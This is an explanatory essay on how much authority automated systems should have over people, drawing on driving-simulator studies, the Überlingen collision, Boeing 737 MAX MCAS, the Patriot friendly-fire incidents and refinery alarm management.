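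A machine can also have a power between advice and control, such as delaying an action or requiring confirmation. Suppose the hospital's security software detects a large outgoing transfer and holds it for ten minutes unless a second member of staff confirms that it is a backup. The staff still make the final decision, but nobody can make it by accident or alone. This works where waiting does little harm. A backup can wait ten minutes, and a driver who wants to change lanes can usually wait for a faster car to pass. A delay doesn't help when the danger comes from doing nothing, as it does on the motorway.

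Another reason for a human check is that a machine can repeat the same error across every copy of a system. If one driver in a thousand misjudges a road sign, the others still drive past it safely, but if the software in a popular car mistakes that sign for a stopped vehicle, every car of that model may brake there until the manufacturer corrects the fault. Drivers can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, if the design allows it. A machine's average error rate doesn't capture this risk, because the same number of errors does more damage when they all happen in the same place or on the same day.

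### One action, the off switch and the goals

Separating authority over a single action from authority over the system removes much of the disagreement. A driver may be unable to cancel an emergency stop once it has begun, yet be free to switch the system off before the journey, so she gives up the last word only for a few seconds. Regulators and manufacturers decide what the system is for, such as whether it should brake for animals as well as people.

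Later amendments to the Convention on Road Traffic allow this arrangement. Since 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven has been compatible with Article 13.1 if it meets international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore no longer requires a driver's veto over each action. Since 2022, it has also allowed an automated driving system to replace the driver, subject to technical regulations and national law.

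The three kinds of authority give people different amounts of time to decide. A person vetoing emergency braking has to act within a second, while a hospital has minutes or hours to turn off security software that keeps disconnecting the wrong servers, and months to decide which servers the software should protect. People are poor at the first task and much better at the other two. The case for human authority is therefore strongest for setting the system's goals and turning it off, and weakest for vetoing actions that leave no time to think.

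An off switch still has to be within reach of someone who knows when to use it, which was the difficulty at Toulouse. It is also a crude remedy, because a driver who switches off automatic braking after one false stop loses its protection on every journey until she turns it on again.

A person who approves each action but has no say over the system can have less power than it seems. A security analyst who accepts or rejects every recommendation has the last word on each one, but if somebody else chose what the software looks for, she makes no decision about the threats it doesn't show her.

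### Whether drivers accept being overruled

People may switch off a machine they dislike, so it matters which interventions they will accept. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested this with ten students, aged 21 to 24, in a moving-base driving simulator. The students drove at about 80 kilometres an hour on an expressway with two lanes in each direction. Every three seconds they had to add two single-digit numbers aloud, which made it harder to anticipate what other cars would do.

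In one scenario, the student's lane was closed ahead, and a faster car was approaching from behind in the blind spot as the student prepared to change lanes. In another, the neighbouring lane was closed, and a faster car cut in front of the student and braked. Each student drove under three conditions: without help, with an audible warning, and with automatic action. The automatic action cancelled the student's steering in the first scenario, keeping the car in its lane, and applied the student's brakes in the second.

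| Crashes | No help | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cutting in | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The students also rated each kind of help on a ten-point scale. For the car cutting in, they accepted automatic braking as readily as the warning. For the lane change, they considered the blocked steering about as effective as the warning but accepted it significantly less (p = 0.018). Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was preferable for the lane change and automatic braking for the car cutting in.

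To explain this, Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The experiment can't settle this, because the two interventions differed in other ways. One acted on the steering and the other on the brakes. The students could also see the car that cut in, so the braking made sense to them, while the blocked steering protected them from a car they probably hadn't seen.

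Surprise could therefore explain the result as well as loss of authority could. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), which probably describes the same experiment, reports that participants accepted action by the system as long as it could not surprise them. If surprise is the problem, a designer can reduce it without giving up the intervention. Inagaki has proposed an additional level of automation, 6.5, at which the machine tells the person what it is about to do and then does it.

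The crash counts also cast some doubt on the theory. According to Inagaki and Sheridan's equations, blocking is the best way to prevent a lane-change accident, and because the software in this experiment never erred, blocking should have prevented them all. Three accidents happened with blocking and one with the warning. That difference is too small to show that warnings are better, but the results don't support the view that blocking is better. Nearly all of these drivers gave up a dangerous lane change when they heard the warning, which is evidence against the idea that advice is useless to people who are mistaken. However, everyone drove without help first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

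A gentler intervention did well in a later experiment. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared a warning with steering that became slightly heavier when a lane change looked dangerous, though the driver could still turn the wheel by pushing harder. *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* (Itoh) reports the crashes in four situations, each tested in ten drives without help, ten with the warning and ten with the heavier steering. Across the four situations, there were 18 crashes in 40 drives without help, four in 40 with the warning and two in 40 with the heavier steering. In the most dangerous situation, all ten drives without help ended in a crash, compared with four of the ten with the warning and none with the heavier steering.

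One of the remaining crashes shows a weakness of leaving the last word to the driver. Two cars were coming up from behind, one of them in the blind spot. Itoh thinks the driver felt the steering stiffen, took it as a warning about the more distant car in the mirror rather than the one in the blind spot, and overrode it because there seemed to be room.

The software in these experiments made no errors, so drivers never had a lane change wrongly blocked. After a few such mistakes, they would probably accept blocking even less.

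### Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

When there is time for a person to review a machine's recommendation, she can be given the last word. Amin and colleagues show that, in theory, a person who reasons perfectly will then never do worse on average than she or the machine would alone, because she gives the recommendation the weight it deserves and adds whatever else she knows.

Real reviewers can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice, an error known as correlation neglect. In the rare disease example, suppose the AI system has read the same scan as the doctor and makes the same mistakes. Its flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the two flags are independent will estimate the chance at 83% and may begin a treatment the patient doesn't need.

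The model makes the effect measurable. A person and a machine each estimate an unknown quantity from a number of equally reliable pieces of evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so more evidence means higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what anyone would expect before seeing the evidence, τₚ the precision of the person's evidence and τₘ that of the machine's. The average squared error is then

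person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₚ)

machine alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₘ)

person who treats all of the machine's evidence as new: 1/T + 2λτₘ/T², where T = τ₀ + τₚ + τₘ

An ideal reviewer uses only the part of the machine's evidence that is new to her. That part has precision n = (1 − λ)² / (1/τₘ − λ²/τₚ), and her error is 1 / (τ₀ + τₚ + n).

The table applies these formulas to a case in which all three precisions are 1. The person and the machine are then equally good, and each working alone would have an error of 0.50.

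| Overlap | Ideal reviewer | Reviewer who counts shared evidence twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

If the reviewer's evidence doesn't overlap with the machine's, she is right to treat the machine's evidence as new. At 90% overlap, a reviewer who does this counts the shared evidence twice and does worse than either she or the machine would alone. She gives the shared evidence too much weight and moves too far from what she had reason to expect beforehand.

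If less than half of the machine's evidence overlaps with the person's, its advice always helps her, even when she double-counts the overlap. Above half, the advice makes her decisions worse unless τₘ exceeds (τ₀ + τₚ)(2λ − 1). If the machine keeps improving and she keeps double-counting, it eventually does better without her. With half of its evidence shared and τ₀ and τₚ both equal to 1, that happens when the machine's evidence is about 1.4 times as precise as hers.

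This is a theory, not an experiment. It considers one kind of mistake and assumes the reviewer knows how precise each source is and has time to think. Real reviewers may also trust a machine too little. Designers can still try to prevent double-counting. An alert could show which readings it has used, so that the operator can tell whether what she knows is new. Amin and colleagues also suggest training machines to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

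Other critics doubt that reviewers contribute much in practice. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize developers and public bodies for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI decision systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate the environmental benefits of their products. They also cite Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

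*Humanwashing*, a position paper with no data of its own, draws on an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone; otherwise, it did better than either. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the other. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that adding a human reviewer to an accurate machine will improve safety.

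The two 2026 papers are compatible. Amin and colleagues show that a reviewer who has her own evidence and uses it well will improve the result. Wilson and colleagues object that organisations rarely show that their reviewers do this. A night clerk who confirms every disconnection after reading the alert text adds no evidence of her own, even if hospital policy gives her the last word.

People can also hand over a decision to an alarm that has no authority to make it. Itoh describes research in which drivers received early collision warnings. Some of them came to brake when they heard the alarm rather than when the situation looked dangerous, and they braked significantly later when the system failed to give a warning.

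Wilson and colleagues want researchers to find out how often reviewers overrule the machine and what they can see when they do. A low rate of overruling could mean that the machine is nearly always right or that the reviewer approves everything. An organisation can find out which by occasionally giving reviewers a recommendation it knows is wrong, with a safeguard that blocks the action. If the night clerk confirms those disconnections too, the hospital should stop counting her approval as protection against false alarms.

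## Designing overrides and settling conflicts between alert and operator

A person's power to stop a machine depends partly on what the machine does when the person doesn't respond. Designers can make the machine wait for consent, or let it act unless the person vetoes the action in time. They can also let it resist the person's actions. Inagaki and Sheridan call this resistance soft protection if the person can overpower it with extra effort, and hard protection if the person can't override it.

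| Design | If the machine is wrong | If the person is late or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action only with consent | Nothing happens unless the person approves the mistake | The hazard remains |
| Action unless vetoed in time | The action goes ahead unless the person recognises the mistake and stops it | The machine makes up for a late response, but a mistaken veto leaves the hazard in place |
| Soft protection | The person can push through, with some effort and delay | The machine prevents the harm only if the person gives way |
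| Hard protection | Nobody can correct the mistake while the intervention lasts | The machine prevents the harm |

Requiring an operator's consent and allowing a veto lead to different outcomes only when the operator doesn't answer. Suppose security software wants to disconnect 100 servers, 90 of which are infected. An analyst always judges correctly but has time to review only half of the infected servers and half of the healthy ones. If the software needs her consent, it disconnects 45 infected servers and no healthy ones, but leaves the other 45 infected servers running. If it acts unless she vetoes, it disconnects all 90 infected servers and five healthy ones. Requiring consent is better only if disconnecting a healthy server does more than nine times as much harm as leaving an infected one running.

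### Warning, stiffening or blocking a lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with both kinds of protection for a driver who is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. Her car first has to infer that she wants to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It then checks whether the lane is safe. If it isn't, her car can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel slightly, or ignore her steering for a while.

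When she does intend to change lanes and the lane really is unsafe, the probabilities of preventing an accident are

warning: P(intent detected) × P(unsafe detected) × P(driver gives up after the warning)

soft protection: P(intent detected) × P(unsafe detected) × P(driver gives up when the wheel stiffens)

hard protection: P(intent detected) × P(unsafe detected)

Like automatic braking, hard protection doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation, so it prevents at least as many accidents as the alternatives. If the lane is safe, all three designs interfere equally often, with probability

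P(intent detected) × P(safe lane classified as unsafe)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose drivers set out to change lanes 100,000 times, and 1,000 of those changes would be dangerous. The car detects 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of unsafe lanes, and it wrongly classifies 2% of safe lanes as unsafe. Drivers abandon the lane change 80% of the time after a warning and 90% of the time when the wheel stiffens.

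| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lane changes prevented | 684 | about 770 | 855 |
| Interventions in safe lane changes | about 1,780 | about 1,780 | about 1,780 |
| What a wrong intervention does | Sounds a chime the driver can ignore | Makes her push harder | Stops her from changing lanes |

Hard protection prevents about 85 more dangerous lane changes than soft protection, but it also blocks about 1,780 safe ones, or 21 for each additional dangerous one prevented. Most of the drivers blocked from a safe lane change would only have to wait, but a driver steering around a ladder in the road could hit it if the car ignores her steering. Hard protection is better only if blocking a safe lane change, instead of just stiffening the wheel, adds on average less than about 1/21 of the harm from a dangerous lane change.

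The calculation assumes that drivers keep yielding to the interventions at the same rate. Only about a third of the interventions in this example are correct, so drivers might learn to push through the stiff wheel, and soft protection would then prevent fewer accidents. Hard protection would not become less effective in this way, but drivers might switch it off.

The car can also intervene when the driver doesn't intend to change lanes. Suppose the system misclassifies 5% of ordinary mirror glances as an intention to change lanes. If a faster car really is approaching, a warning system will then sound an unnecessary chime on nearly 5% of those glances. Soft or hard protection would activate just as often, but the driver wouldn't feel it because she isn't turning the wheel, so the warning is the most intrusive of the three for this kind of error. Protection loses this advantage if the designer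 adds a sound to signal that it is active.

Inagaki and Sheridan point out that inferring what a driver intends is harder than detecting whether she is braking. Waiting until she starts to steer would reduce mistaken inferences but leave less time for a warning. They also doubt that a single threshold for an "unsafe" lane can satisfy every driver, since drivers differ in skill and in how they judge risk.

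One suggestion is to let the machine take control without asking and let the driver take it back. Soft protection does this for lane changes. The approach also applies to automatic braking, where an override would let an attentive driver cancel braking triggered by a false alarm.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

A pilot can face a different conflict when a machine and another person give opposite instructions. This happened in 2002, before a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both planes. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed almost at right angles.

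A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains that his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The remaining controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his radar. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

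FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* sets out what happened in the last minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces nearby traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
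| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb. The copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, objected that TCAS was saying to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the Boeing was approaching from the left.

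The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the controller didn't take in their report and never learned that his instruction conflicted with TCAS. He was speaking to the Airbus, and part of the message was incomprehensible because both Boeing pilots had transmitted at once.

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to put the controller first. Their operations manual called following air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow TCAS instructions. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that clearly put TCAS first. Both crews were therefore following their training, but their companies' rules were incompatible.

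Something similar had happened in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise, unless following TCAS would be too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation site, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS instructions priority over controllers' instructions.

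This priority makes sense because TCAS gives an instruction only when the usual means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and by then crews have little time to ask a controller about it. TCAS also coordinates the two crews' manoeuvres, while the controller may not know that either crew has received an instruction. The priority applies to only one kind of decision and lasts for less than a minute, so it doesn't imply that TCAS is better than a controller at managing traffic in general.

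In 2004, BFU proposed a more precise division of authority. Pilots should follow a TCAS instruction unless it would endanger the aircraft, but they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could therefore refuse an instruction but not cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, because the Boeing's crew had taken 23 seconds to report theirs by radio, and even a prompt report can be missed.

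### Letting the autopilot follow the instruction

A priority rule doesn't make pilots respond faster. The designers of TCAS expected an aircraft to be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds of an instruction. The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS instruction, but the aircraft took about 14 seconds to reach that rate.

On many airliners, pilots still disconnect the autopilot and fly the instruction by hand. Airbus has developed a function that lets the autopilot fly it instead. Regulators first approved this for the A380 in 2009, and Airbus later extended it to other models. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time, and when it is off, the display guides them through the manoeuvre.

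This replaces consent with a veto. The aircraft flies the coordinated manoeuvre unless the crew intervenes, even if the crew is slow or undecided. If both aircraft over Überlingen had had this function and their autopilots had been on, each could have started its manoeuvre without waiting for the crew to discuss it. The Tupolev's crew could still have disconnected the autopilot to follow the controller, so the priority rule would still have been needed.

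### Pilots fighting the aircraft

An override can also fail because the automation counteracts it. In 1994, one of the pilots of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing away. As Inagaki describes it, the pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but didn't follow the right procedure to cancel it. To continue the landing, he pushed the nose down with the elevator, the movable surface at the tail. The autopilot treated this as a disturbance and used the larger stabiliser to raise the nose. The harder he pushed, the more the autopilot compensated, until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

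The pilot could apply force against the automation, as with soft protection, but his force didn't take authority away from the autopilot, so the two continued to work against each other. A safer design would have disengaged the autopilot when the pilot pushed hard on the controls.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a related problem. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

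The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, but it could activate again five seconds after they released the switches. Each activation could move the stabiliser a long way, and there was no limit on the number of activations.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, but after he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too small and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the stabiliser's electric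 motor and landed safely.

The MCAS override that worked on one flight thus went unused on the next. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure, but the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, which divided the crew's attention. Pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

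*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that companies justify any departure from their usual design philosophy and make it clear to existing users. This applies to the change to the control column, because pilots who moved from an older 737 had reason to expect the old behaviour.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor after MCAS had pushed the nose down. That left them to turn the stabiliser back by hand, which they couldn't do because the aircraft was flying so fast. They apparently switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

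MCAS had too much authority because one unreliable reading could trigger actions that pilots struggled to reverse. In November 2020, American regulators approved a redesign that improved its accuracy and reduced its authority. The software now compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Regulators also required simulator training.

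Comparing the sensors makes false activations rarer, but MCAS may then be unavailable when one sensor has failed and the nose really is too high. Boeing could accept this because the aircraft remains controllable without MCAS.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft has even more power over the controls, but it intervenes much more selectively. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard, returning control to the pilot once clear of the ground.

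The recovery system activates only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so an earlier recovery would interfere with many safe manoeuvres. Waiting also provides better evidence that the pilot isn't going to respond. Pilots can override a recovery with the controls or suspend the system with a switch.

In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. The F-16's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. A system that needed his consent could not have acted while he was unconscious. His ability to override the system did no harm because he had no reason to use it.

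By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten F-16 pilots. This is strong evidence of its value, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash. But we can't calculate a success rate from that figure, because it leaves out unnecessary recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent.

Late activation is harder to use in other situations. A fighter can pull up sharply at the last moment, but an airliner full of passengers responds more slowly and can't safely manoeuvre as hard. The fighter's system also relies on a map of ground that rarely changes, while a car's system has to predict what other drivers will do.

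### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents

People had more time to intervene when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crew of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F-18 died. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned the Army about the system's automation in 1992.

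*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways to operate the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, it needs an operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft that are much easier to confuse with a threat, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode.

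That changed during the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too quickly for people to direct every step. Hawley believes the Army's satisfaction with the results led it to trust the mode too much. The Army reduced its crews' training and experience even though their work had become harder.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several safeguards that failed together. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault the crew didn't know about. The Patriot software used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery also lacked communications equipment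 that would have given its operators a better picture of the surrounding airspace.

The operators had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the operators had waited, because its flight path was changing.

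According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so they seem to have mistakenly consented to a launch rather than failed to veto an automatic one. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The rules left the decision to the crew, who had little reason, given their training and information, to decide against the machine.

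Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before it fired. Interference between radars then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's own seeker found the F-18 instead.

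This override depended on people keeping an obstacle in place, and an ordinary command removed it. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

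The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also considered the automatic protocol a poor match for the war. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny error rate could be dangerous. Two wrong engagements amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of all Patriot engagements, a rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

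The automatic mode had some justification. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and it thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise says that automation would have made more sense under heavy attack, but that with mostly friendly aircraft in the sky, the operators were not in a position to question the sensor data.

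The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force went further and prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. The rule protects friendly aircraft, but it can leave a battery useless against the threat it was built for. A better compromise might allow automatic fire only against tracks that software can reliably distinguish from aircraft. That standard would have to be demanding, because a false track led to the loss of the F-18.

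The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably through long periods of inactivity. He also writes that official requirements for "positive human control" have sometimes meant little more than having somebody at the console. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

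### Conditions for a usable override

These accidents suggest several conditions an override must meet before a designer can rely on it. The designer can check these conditions in a simulator or a trial, preferably with operators who don't know when a fault will occur.

1. **There is enough time.** The time available runs from the first sign of a mistake to the last moment at which stopping the machine would still help. It must cover noticing the problem, understanding it and acting. If most operators can't do this in time, the designer should give the machine only the authority it would deserve without them.
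2. **The operator can tell that the machine is wrong.** This usually takes information that the machine hasn't used, such as a second sensor or a radio link to somebody with a wider view.
3. **The action is simple and has an obvious effect.** Operators need to know which mode the system is in and what each command will do in that mode. A command that sounds like preparation should not fire a missile.
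4. **The machine stays stopped.** It should not resume until the operator allows it to, and it should never treat the operator's correction as a disturbance to overcome.
5. **The operator can undo what has already happened.** A limit on each action is not enough if the machine can repeat it. The total effect must stay within what a person can reverse at the speeds and forces found in a real emergency.
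6. **Everyone involved knows who has priority.** This includes people outside the control room or cockpit whose instructions could conflict with the machine's. Where several machines coordinate their actions, operators may need permission to refuse an instruction but not to do the opposite.
7. **The organisation expects people to use it.** Training should include convincing false alarms, and managers should not punish an operator for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the safest choice for the operator's career may be to let the machine continue.

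Some systems can't meet all of these conditions. An emergency brake, for example, may have to act before the driver can understand why. The designer can compensate by keeping the intervention short, activating it as late as possible and limiting the harm it can do when it is wrong. If the machine could cause a disaster before a person can understand what it is doing, and waiting is safe, it should need a person's consent to act. If waiting is also dangerous, an override won't solve the problem, and the designer needs a more accurate detector or another way to control the hazard.

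## Giving every alert a defined response in plants, hospitals and security centres

An alert that leaves the action to a person works only if that person knows what to do and has time to do it. The school's gas detector does not meet these conditions because nobody is assigned to respond to the lamp. Refineries and chemical plants have the same problem on a larger scale, since one control room can have thousands of alarms. They address this by giving every alarm a defined response or removing it.

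### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators tried to keep one unit running, a cracker that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. The outlet valve on one of its vessels had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the vessel and overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare, and one of those pipes broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

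Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reports that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. Its leaflet *Better alarm handling* records that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needed just 30 seconds to read, understand and deal with each alarm, the two could have handled only about 44 of them.

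HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists excessive alarms as one of several causes. The control room screens also gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might therefore not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators more time to notice that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it.

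### Deciding which alarms to keep

Engineers call the review of a plant's alarms, one at a time, alarm rationalisation. It forms part of two related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. According to Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), operators will be dependable only if they believe that every alarm is valid and requires a response. Reviewers can work through each alarm in this order:

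1. Name the hazard that the alarm is meant to prevent.
2. Write down the response, including who makes it and how they can tell that it has worked.
3. Compare the time the response takes with the time available before the harm.
4. Write down what happens if nobody responds.
5. Keep, change or remove the alarm, and record the reason.

The table applies these steps to four invented signals.

| Signal | Response | Time needed | Time available | If nobody responds | Decision |
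|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank too full | Operator closes the inlet valve | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Tank overflows | Keep, with high priority |
| Pump stopped as planned | None | None | Not applicable | No harm | Record it in the log |
| Filter partly blocked | Technician replaces it | 2 hours | 1 week | Production slows | Send it to maintenance |
| Pressure rising fast in a vessel | Operator opens a relief valve | 2 minutes | 20 seconds | Vessel bursts | Make the response automatic |

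Only the tank alarm belongs on the operator's main screen. The pressure signal reports the most dangerous of the four conditions, but an alarm for it would be useless because the vessel would burst before anyone could respond.

Regulators give similar guidance. HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response, and operators to have enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), written for offshore oil and gas, treats a change that never needs a response as an event to be logged. Warnings that the control room can't act on should go to someone who can.

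The Norwegian rule counts purely mental work as a response, so almost any message could qualify as an alert if the operator only has to be aware of it. A reviewer can close this loophole by asking what the operator would do differently after reading the message.

The time available depends on where the designer sets the alarm limit. The tank in the table overflows at 95% full, and a fault can raise the level by 2 percentage points a minute. An alarm at 85% leaves exactly the five minutes the operator needs. An alarm at 65% leaves 15 minutes, but if the level often reaches 70% in normal operation, most alarms will be false. An alarm at 75% leaves ten minutes and avoids most false alarms. If normal operation took the level up to 90%, no limit would work, and the designer would have to measure something else, such as how fast the tank is filling.

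Alarms kept after the review need priorities. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate bases these on how serious the preventable consequences are and how little time is left to prevent them. It recommends no more than four priorities. Of the alarms that occur, about 80% should have the lowest priority, 15% the next and 5% high priority. If half the alarms had high priority, operators would again have to choose among them without help.

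### Alarm rates and alarm floods

A plant can have sensible individual alarms and still produce too many at once. The Directorate gives these guidelines for average rates:

| Conditions | Average rate | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Steady operation | One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Steady operation | One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
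| Steady operation | More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Major upset | Less than one a minute | Should be manageable |
| Major upset | 2 to 10 a minute | Hard to cope with |
| Major upset | More than 10 a minute | Definitely excessive |

Above ten a minute, the Directorate expects operators to give up on the alarm system. Milford Haven's last 11 minutes averaged 25 a minute.

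EEMUA 191, a widely used British industry guide, sets similar targets. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, these are no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Alarm management* also describes an Esso site where operators normally dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, or one every four or five minutes. Investigators of one incident counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

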